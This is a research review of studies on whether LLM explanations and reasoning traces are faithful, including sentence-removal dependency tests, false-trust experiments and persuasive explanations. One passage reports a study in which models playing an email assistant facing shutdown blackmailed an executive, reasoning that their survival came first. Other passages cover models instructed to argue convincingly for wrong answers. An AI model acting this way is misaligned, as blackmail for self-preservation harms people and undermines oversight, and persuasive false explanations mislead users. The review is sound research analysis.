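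An average cannot show whether confidence was useless for judging individual explanations. If people were most confident when they were right, their ratings could still help researchers pick out the better explanations. Comparing confidence with success on each follow-up would test this without new participants.

The gap between confidence and performance also appears when people answer questions themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose during the experiment. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems to its users. It also reviews research in which explanations changed users' perceptions but did not improve their performance, and sometimes made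 it worse.

Fluent writing may widen the gap between ratings and usefulness. Hong and Roth used a separate method to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced a model's answer. When they quoted that sentence in a fixed template, GPT-5 mini's exact predictions improved by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini turned the same evidence into a fluent one-sentence explanation, they improved by only about 2 points. The rewriting may have removed useful details along with the clumsy wording. Raters who reward good writing could easily prefer the fluent version, even though it helped prediction less.

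### Explanations that edit the input

A model can also explain a prediction by changing the input just enough to reverse the prediction. For a film review that calls a movie "dull, predictable", it might replace those words with "engaging, enjoyable". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model labelled a text, edited it to reverse the label, and then labelled the edited version. The study counted an explanation as faithful if the label changed.

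Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own label 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time. Across all the tests, this rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The larger models' edits also more often changed words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

Part of this trend may reflect skill at editing rather than self-knowledge. Anyone who understands film reviews can change "dull" to "engaging", and almost any classifier will then change its label. Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether one model's edits reverse another model's labels equally often. The February study included a control of this kind, which made its result more convincing.

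The study compared three prompts. The baseline prompt asked for a minimal edit. The chat-history prompt made the same request in the same conversation as the original prediction. The rationale-guided prompt had the model first list the words that had caused its prediction and then change only those. The table averages the published results over both tasks and all ten models.

| Prompt | Edits that reversed the label | Edits on words that people marked as evidence |
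|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.8% | 40.1% |
| Chat history | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| Rationale-guided | 62.9% | 46.5% |

The explanations from the rationale-guided prompt looked most like human ones but were less faithful than those from the chat-history prompt. A rater who looked for the evidence people would cite would therefore tend to favour the less faithful explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the rationales may reflect the prompt's structure more than the model's decision.

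The loss of faithfulness is less general than their summary implies. The rationale-guided prompt reversed slightly more labels than the baseline on average and did better in 11 of 20 cases. It did worse in all six tests of the three largest Qwen models, and the largest fell from 94.0% to 82.9% on film reviews. So the declines were mostly in models that were already good at the task.

Reversing the label is also an incomplete test, because a drastic edit can do it without showing where the model's decision boundary lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used tables small enough to find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. On income predictions, seven models reversed the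 label 97% of the time on average when any edit was allowed, but only 36% of the time when asked for the smallest sufficient edit, mostly because their edits were then too small. More capable models were not clearly better, which makes it less likely that the trend with size in the later study reflects growing self-knowledge alone.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for faithful explanations. They inserted a word, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and checked whether the insertion changed the model's answer. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not.

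As in the test of CLUE, the measure of faithfulness was the correlation between an insertion's effect and its mention in the explanation. For hints, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen 3 8B. For random words, it reached 0.536 and 0.404. In tests with hints, the improvement carried over to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.691. It carried over poorly between hints and random words. The highest correlation there was 0.178, for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on hints. The models may therefore have learned mostly to report particular kinds of influence.

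Cheah and colleagues also point out that they labeled which insertions mattered before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. Some of the gain could come from models changing their answers to fit the old labels, rather than from more honest explanations.

Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion. The researchers warn that this could remove context people need. They did not collect human ratings, but raters who value new information and detail might well prefer the explanations from before training.

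## Readers asked which reasoning steps mattered to the model

Prediction tests depend on whether people can apply an explanation to a new question. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked about the model's process more directly. They showed people part of a reasoning trace and asked which earlier sentence the model had needed in order to write the next one. They had already measured these dependencies, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. Ratings of how helpful a trace is, such as those that Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) collected for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cannot be marked this way.

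### Removing one sentence at a time

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two open-weight reasoning models, working on 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. In one problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Its trace begins with six sentences, four of them lettered as answer options:

1. (A) "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
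2. (B) A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
3. A remark that it needs the weekly total.
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) A remark that it will start with the components.
6. A statement that he runs 3 sprints per session, 3 times a week.

The next sentence, called the target, is "Each sprint is 60 meters." To test whether it depended on A, the researchers deleted A, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. They then restored A and repeated the procedure with other sentences. The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance could not affect the result. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the target, the deleted sentence had influenced the target:

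s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁ … s_t₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_t₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the problem, s_c is the deleted sentence and s_t is the target. M is the next sentence the model writes after the text in brackets, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. A language model scored the similarity of each pair on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and excluded the scores in between.

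Each test question offered one influential sentence and three others drawn at random from the sentences without influence. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the target's replacement. For the sprint question, this was "So first, maybe I should find". Without sentence B, the model could still get the 60 metres from the problem, but B is a tempting choice because it mentions that number.

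Sentence 6 could not be an option because it comes just before the target. Deleting it would return the model to the point where it wrote that sentence, and the model would write it again. This exclusion leaves a gap, because *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest dependencies in reasoning traces are between nearby steps. Participants may have missed mainly the weaker, more distant dependencies.

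### Accuracy close to guessing

Levy and colleagues recruited 80 people with university degrees and English as their first language, and paid bonuses for high scores. Everyone answered the same 50 questions. They got 29.3% right (one figure caption gives 29.0%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who already knew about reasoning traces. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and taking longer did not help.

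Readers chose correctly 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% of the time on Qwen3-32B's. On Qwen's traces, they would have done better by choosing at random, so something in the text must have led them to choose the wrong sentences. The difference between the models is statistically significant, but the main test accounted only for variation between participants. Each model had only about 25 questions, several from the same trace, so the difference might not hold for other questions.

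The table shows the four published questions on which at least half the participants chose the same wrong sentence. Qwen generated three of the four traces.

| Target | Most popular choice | Influential sentence | What the model wrote without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has" |
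| "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be" |
| Does restarting the download lose all progress? | Windows forces a restart partway through the download | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the house's value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value" |

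In every case, the popular choice is obviously related in content to the target. Readers seem to have looked for the sentence a person would have needed as a premise.

### Agreement without accuracy

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, far more agreement than random choices would produce. The majority was right on only 40% of these questions, or 10 of 25. (The abstract of the latest version gives 42%, but that would be 10.5 questions. The results section gives 40% throughout.)

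On the other 15, at least half of the participants made the same mistake. A researcher without an answer key would have seen clear majorities and might have concluded that readers could follow the model's process. Researchers commonly combine several people's judgements into one label by taking the majority choice, but here that would have produced more wrong labels than right ones.

Stronger agreement did not mean greater accuracy either. The most popular sentence was right 40% of the time both across all 50 questions and on the 25 with high agreement, though with so few high-agreement questions, the 95% range for their figure runs from about 21% to 61%. Levy and colleagues report that accuracy fell as they raised the level of agreement required. Majorities did somewhat better than individuals, so the shared reading had some value.

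The participants' correct answers were also concentrated in a few questions. On the 10 questions that most participants got right, at least 400 of the 800 answers were correct. That leaves at most 772 correct answers among the other 3,200, or 24%, which is no better than guessing.

Raters can agree about a model's process and still be wrong, and here the researchers could count how often that happened. A moderate kappa for ratings of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the raters have understood the model.

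However, agreement in this study was lower than the word "majority" may suggest. Levy and colleagues do not report Kappa. If exactly half the participants choose one sentence and the rest spread evenly over the other three, a third of all pairs of participants match. Chance agreement is about 25%, so Kappa is only 0.11. If two thirds choose the same sentence, Kappa is 0.31. The study therefore does not show directly that readers with a high Kappa can be wrong about a model's process.

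In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) marked how each step in a reasoning trace connects to earlier ones, for example as a conclusion from a premise or as a check on a calculation. Two annotators worked independently on each of 31 traces, and they agreed closely on the connections (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92).

The researchers then compared connections of this kind with causal measurements from inside a model. They used a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which blocks the model's attention to one step and records how much the word probabilities in a later step change. On competition maths problems, these measurements predicted the connections better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to its nearest neighbours. Language models had annotated most of the traces used in this comparison, and labelling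 errors may explain some of the mismatch. Still, people can agree almost perfectly about how the parts of a text connect while the model's measured dependencies follow a different pattern.

### What the removal test detects

One objection is that a sentence may matter only for style. In the trace for a question about the price of 16 glasses, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see." removed the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?", 17 sentences later. The model had already worked out the total of $64 by then, so the deletion changed whether it checked the total but probably not its answer. A reader could miss this dependency and still understand why the model answered $64.

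Always choosing the most probable word can also exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. If the model is 51% likely to continue with "Wait" and 49% likely to continue with "Therefore", a deletion that lowers the chance of "Wait" to 49% and raises that of "Therefore" to 51% produces a completely different sentence. Another deletion might lower the chance of "Wait" from 99% to 60%, but the sentence would stay the same and the test would find no influence.

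Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to judge causal influence, and that researchers should generate many continuations. They also point out that a model may write deleted content again later. In the removal test on the download question, after the sentence about breaking the problem into parts was deleted, Qwen wrote almost the same sentence in place of the target. It might have gone on to ask about the lost progress one sentence later, in which case the deletion only delayed the target.

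The same ability to produce a thought again can hide an influence. In the question about the house, the popular choice and the target are both statements that a 100% increase doubles the value. When the researchers deleted the popular choice, the model still wrote the target, so the test found no dependency. But the model may have used the earlier statement when it was there.

Redundancy also makes some questions impossible to settle by logic. In the problem about sheep, one sentence of the trace states that Seattle has 20 sheep, and another that Charleston has four times as many. Both facts also appear elsewhere in the trace and in the problem itself, so deleting either sentence removes no information. Participants had to guess which deletion would change the model's wording. The instructions did ask for that, but it differs from asking for the model's reasons.

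Sentences that sound like style can still affect the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each point in a trace and measured how much each sentence changed the final answer, using difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that carried out calculations. "Let me break this down" may therefore steer a trace, and readers may be wrong to dismiss it as filler, though this is harder to argue for "Okay, let's see."

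Using a language model to judge changes in meaning is a smaller concern. Levy and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 1.5%. Errors that rare could not reduce good performance to 29%. But the check does not show that every change was important. For one target, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", the replacement began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which starts the same calculation in a different way.

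*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2025) later proposed a broader explanation of why readers go wrong. It compares a reasoning model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add only one word each time. That person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private code, and an observer could easily misread it. The analogy explains how a trace can be useful to the model without explaining its answer to a reader. However, a private code isn't needed to explain the 2025 results, because repeated information and a sensitive test could produce many of the same mistakes.

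### Easy arithmetic

Levy and colleagues chose simple problems so that participants could focus on the dependencies, and both models solved every problem. But a model may hardly depend on its trace for such problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on GSM8K and two harder collections. They took a trace that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, for example by changing a number, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

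With Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, compared with 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Different kinds of alteration do not explain the gap, since the rate still rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on harder arithmetic when the changes in both were numerical. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed a weaker pattern and recovered from the errors more often.

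On GSM8K, then, the answer rarely depends on any one sentence. Levy and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other subjects, but their experiment cannot show whether readers would do better or worse on hard problems. Readers might do better because a wrong step has visible consequences, or worse because the traces are longer and harder to follow.

### From single sentences to the reason for an answer

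A reader can miss one dependency and still see the main reason for an answer. Levy and colleagues describe recognising dependencies as a necessary condition for understanding the process, which is too strong if it means every dependency. Someone can understand why a model multiplied 8 by 8 without knowing what prompted it to double-check. The targets also came only from the first 20 sentences of each trace, and those sentences often just set up the problem.

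Macar and colleagues studied a case in which the apparent main reason had little effect. Four models played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some traces, the model wrote that its survival took precedence over ethical considerations, then blackmailed the executive. When the researchers generated new continuations without such statements, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The researchers caution that this does not rule out self-preservation as a cause inside the model. Readers of these traces would probably take self-preservation to be the motive, but the researchers did not test this.

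*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the 2025 experiment and addresses several of these objections, but with language models as the readers. The researchers measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its original final answer. They estimated this probability from 50 continuations at each point, so they did not have to delete anything or judge whether two sentences meant the same. They counted a step as consequential if the change was very probably larger than 10 percentage points.

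In one example, a model working on a geometry problem wrote two sentences that look equally important. The first, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. After the later one, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential, and the share was even lower on easy problems. Language models that judged importance from the text did better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, which was close to the achievable limit. In traces that ended in the right answer, only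 8% to 16% were.

The trained models' success with wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the step that matters is often the one that states the answer. The results for right answers are more relevant to rating studies that show people only correct predictions. The main tests used traces from a very small model with its long reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not apply to DeepSeek-R1. But the tests did use harder problems and the final answer, and judging importance from the text alone was still difficult. Training helped, which suggests that traces contain clues an untrained reader misses. It is not yet known whether people could learn to use them.

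In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed people reasoning traces in six formats and asked them to find errors. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step traces were better for checking the reasoning. The preferred formats also led people to report more errors in correct traces.

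## Explanations from a different model, rated more helpful than the reasoning trace

Lim and colleagues compared six formats of reasoning, all generated by GPT-5. Palod and colleagues instead compared explanations from two different models. Some participants read the reasoning trace that DeepSeek-R1 generated before its answer, while others read an argument for the same answer by DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing that answer. Participants who read V3's argument were far more likely to say that the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

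### Five versions of the same answers

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of maths, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight problems with R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger pool.

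The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- R1's answer alone
- the answer with R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with V3's argument that it was correct
- the answer with V3's arguments for and against it

For the one-sided version, V3 received the problem and R1's answer, but not the trace, and had to explain in at most 250 words why the answer was correct. The prompt gave V3 no option to object, so it wrote justifications for R1's wrong answers too.

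Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement. They then rated their confidence and trust. Finally, those who had seen more than just the answer replied yes or no to "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" This question is close to an informativeness scale, but it is about the model.

### Helpful for understanding what?

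The first column of figures below comes directly from the paper. The other two follow from combining its published percentages.

| Version | Rated helpful | When R1 was right | When R1 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's argument for the answer | 83.0% | 84% | 82% |
| V3's arguments for and against | 72.4% | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of R1's trace | 64.0% | 66% | 62% |
| R1's trace | 56.5% | 62% | 51% |

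People rated V3's argument more helpful than R1's reasoning trace by 26.5 percentage points. If the ratings had depended on a text's connection to the answer, the trace should have scored higher, because R1 produced its answer with the trace in view, whereas V3 wrote its argument after the answer was fixed. In the 2020 study of ELV, people also gave fair scores to generators unrelated to the predictions, but they rated ELV's own generator higher.

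V3 might still have described R1's method correctly. In the example Palod and colleagues published, both models solve an integral by using the function's symmetry to remove an exponential term and then integrating by parts. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so the two models may often solve problems in similar ways. A participant who read V3's version would have learned roughly what R1 had written, in a tidier form.

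This defence is much weaker for R1's wrong answers. V3 had to construct its own argument for an answer that did not follow from the problem, and its input did not show where R1 had gone wrong. Participants still found these arguments helpful 82% of the time, almost as often as V3's arguments for right answers. They found R1's trace helpful much less often, although it at least preceded the wrong answer.

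The ratings also depended on whether participants believed the answer. They found the trace helpful 76% of the time when they accepted the answer and 21% when they rejected it. Many may therefore have rated whether the reasoning convinced them, not whether it showed how R1 reached its answer. Some may also have rejected the answer because they couldn't follow the trace, and called the trace unhelpful for the same reason. Belief mattered less for V3's one-sided argument, which participants found helpful 87% of the time when they accepted the answer and 75% when they rejected it.

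### How good a record the trace is

R1's trace is more likely than V3's argument to describe how R1 reached its answer, but it is not a transcript of the computation. The sentence-removal experiments showed that sentences in the trace can depend on each other differently than a reader would expect. The answer may also not depend on the visible steps in the way it appears to.

In an experiment from *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave models grade-school maths problems, each with a correct chain of reasoning whose last sentence had been changed to state a wrong answer. A small model trained on R1's outputs was right 99% of the time with the original ending. With the altered ending, it was right 2% of the time and gave the planted answer the other 98%. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, was still right 94% of the time with the altered ending.

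In ordinary use, a model writes the last line itself after writing the steps, so the steps can still affect the answer through that line. Traces could therefore still matter a great deal, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model checks its answer against all the reasoning above it.

Palod and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of any of the texts, and R1's traces may have deserved low ratings. V3's arguments seem less likely to have deserved 83.0% for showing how R1 reached its answers, particularly the wrong ones.

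### Length and presentation

V3's arguments were easier to read, which is one reason to prefer them. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that R1's traces tend to be longer and wordier than summaries or post hoc explanations of them. People who read R1's traces rated the mental demand of Bhambri and colleagues' rating task at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for those who read post hoc explanations. The trace for the integral goes over the symmetry rule more than once, is often interrupted by doubts, and ends with a discussion of how to format the answer for a computer.

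Length does not explain the whole difference. The summaries had about the same word limit as V3's arguments but scored 19 points lower. In the integral example, the summary skips the integration by parts with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", while V3 works through it. Participants may have wanted a worked solution.

Longer text can earn higher ratings. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a model divided its reasoning into self-contained steps with links between them, which made its responses about three times as long. Eighty people then checked maths answers, half of them wrong. The group given the restructured reasoning rated it higher than the other group rated ordinary reasoning, both for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the initial answers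 correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the restructuring may have done no harm, but there was no sign of the benefit that people perceived.

Highly rated explanations are sometimes also the most helpful. In Lim and colleagues' study, the plain step-by-step traces worked best for checking, and participants also rated them easiest to understand.

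### Accepting right and wrong answers

Whether the explanations helped people judge R1's answers is a separate matter, which Palod and colleagues could check because they knew the correct answers. Their main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

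| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| V3's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

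These figures do not support some of the paper's main claims. False trust was highest with no explanation, and every kind of explanation lowered it, yet Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that traces and post hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. They acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, and attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

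The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. V3's one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but by 13.6 points for correct answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones. The abstract's claim that traces and post hoc explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct, fits the results for V3's argument better than those for the trace.

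Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 20.8 points when shown arguments for and against, 21.0 points when shown the trace, and 6.2 points when shown the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also describe the arguments for and against as the only version that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the trace did about as well by this measure. The two-sided version had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when a mistake has serious consequences. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had earlier reported a similar benefit for fact-checking, where 80 crowdworkers relied too much on wrong explanations and showing them both sides reduced the problem.

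People found V3's one-sided argument helpful much more often than the trace, but it was no better at helping them act well.

The significance tests do little to settle these comparisons because they all compare the other versions with V3's two-sided argument (for and against). None tests whether an explanation increased false trust compared with no explanation. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between problems, people accepted wrong answers more often with V3's one-sided argument than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). They also made fewer correct judgements with the answer alone than with the two-sided argument (p = 0.032). The trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided argument on either measure.

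Both significant results are fragile. They are among 15 comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler calculation in the same appendix gives a range of −2.6 to 17.0 points for the 7.3-point advantage in correct judgements over the answer alone. The differences in helpfulness are much firmer. Participants rated the one-sided argument more helpful than the two-sided argument, and the two-sided argument more helpful than the trace (both p < 0.001).

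The sample was also small. Judging from the published percentages, two of the versions had results from only 24 people, and half of all responses concerned the same four problems. If every response were independent, the 95% range for the trace's 14.6-point effect on right answers would be about 2 to 28 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. All the answers came from one model, which others have long since surpassed. Real systems are also rarely wrong exactly half the time, and the pattern of acceptance might differ with a model that is usually right.

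### Rating correctness without knowing the subject

Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, they judged 46.7% of R1's answers correctly with the answer alone, 51.2% with V3's one-sided argument and 58.9% with the trace. Their accuracy with V3's argument was close to chance. When participants said they knew the answer, the figures were 80.0%, 76.9% and 63.6%, but from far fewer responses.

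Any correctness scale requires raters to have something to compare the explanation with. A rater can check an explanation about a restaurant review by reading the review, but someone who cannot solve an integral has only the explanation to go on, so a high correctness score would mostly reflect how convincing the explanation was.

*e-ViL* had raters answer the question themselves first so that the explanation would not shape their judgement. This works only if raters can answer the question. Palod and colleagues asked for an answer only from participants who said they knew it immediately, so the explanation could shape everyone else's judgement from the start.

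Knowing the subject does not fully protect people either. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, GPT-4o wrote arguments about everyday questions that most adults can answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is private, and against it by saying that many people share theirs.

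Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) in each condition. Half the answers were correct and half were wrong options from the same questions. The table gives the average ratings for two datasets, one about social situations and one about general common sense.

| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
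| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, while arguments against correct answers lowered theirs by more than a full point. In one extreme case, the question was what Riley had to do before using a blanket to keep warm, and the correct answer was to get one from the closet. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that Riley evidently had the blanket already. This was irrelevant because the question was about what happened earlier, but the answer's average rating still fell by 3.2 points.

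Arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings too. The researchers suggest that defending something obvious as "plausible" makes it sound less than certain. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, who may have been more generous. The shift for supporting arguments on the social questions was also the only one not statistically significant. Comparing arguments for and against is safer, since the researchers collected both sets of ratings for this study. On average, the same answer scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for it than with one against it.

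Every kind of argument also made it harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, correct answers scored 1.77 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.94 points higher on the general ones. With supporting arguments, the gap fell to 1.03 and 1.05. Showing both sides reduced it to 0.97 and 1.46, the opposite of what Palod and colleagues found for two-sided arguments about exam problems.

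The difference may come from what the raters already knew. Two-sided arguments can give people who cannot solve a problem reasons to doubt a wrong answer, but people who already have a good answer may gain little from them and may abandon it. Palod and colleagues' participants who claimed to know the answer did worse with the arguments for and against (61.5% correct) than with the answer alone (80.0%), but that group was so small that this is only weak evidence.

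An explanation would tend to push all raters' judgements in the same direction, so adding raters to a study would not remove its influence. That influence could even raise the raters' agreement, and therefore Kappa.

### Wrong answers made to look right

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) reported earlier evidence of the same problem in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They told three language models to convince an audience that the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions was correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing that answer was before and after reading the explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant.

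The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the three models' ratings differed by up to 0.78 points before the explanation, more than any explanation changed them. These initial ratings should have been about the same, since the crowdworkers had not yet read anything the models wrote. The crowdworkers who rated GPT-4's explanations may have been stricter from the start, which left more room for an increase.

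The crowdworkers also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. That rating may be right, since an argument for a wrong answer can consist largely of true statements. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5's explanation for the wrong answer "trouble" was that governments have to deal with many problems, which is true. An explanation that leads readers to the wrong answer can therefore score high on a correctness scale that covers only the truth of its statements.

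Ajwani and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their results show what persuasive explanations can do rather than how often ordinary ones mislead. The same limit applies to *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, in which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. V3's one-sided arguments are closer to everyday use, because people often ask a model to explain an answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

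Replacing human raters with language models does not reliably help. Ajwani and colleagues also had three models rate the commonsense answers, and two of them rated the wrong answers as more convincing when explanations were added. The average rating rose from 1.64 to 3.01 for Vicuna-33B and from 3.35 to 3.70 for WizardLM-70B, while Mixtral-8x7B's barely changed. These scores are somewhat suspect because each rater's average with explanations was the same to two decimal places regardless of which model wrote the explanations. The researchers warn that some of the models' ratings may not reflect the content.

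*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions, though only 23.2% were correct, and accepted even more after seeing the reasoning behind them. The researchers suggest that reasoning can mislead weaker judges because it may stay coherent after an early mistake. On GSM8K, where about 94% of the answers were correct, reasoning pushed the acceptance rates of some weak judges close to 100%, which made them look more accurate than they were. Rating studies that show people only correct predictions could hide the same tendency to accept wrong answers.
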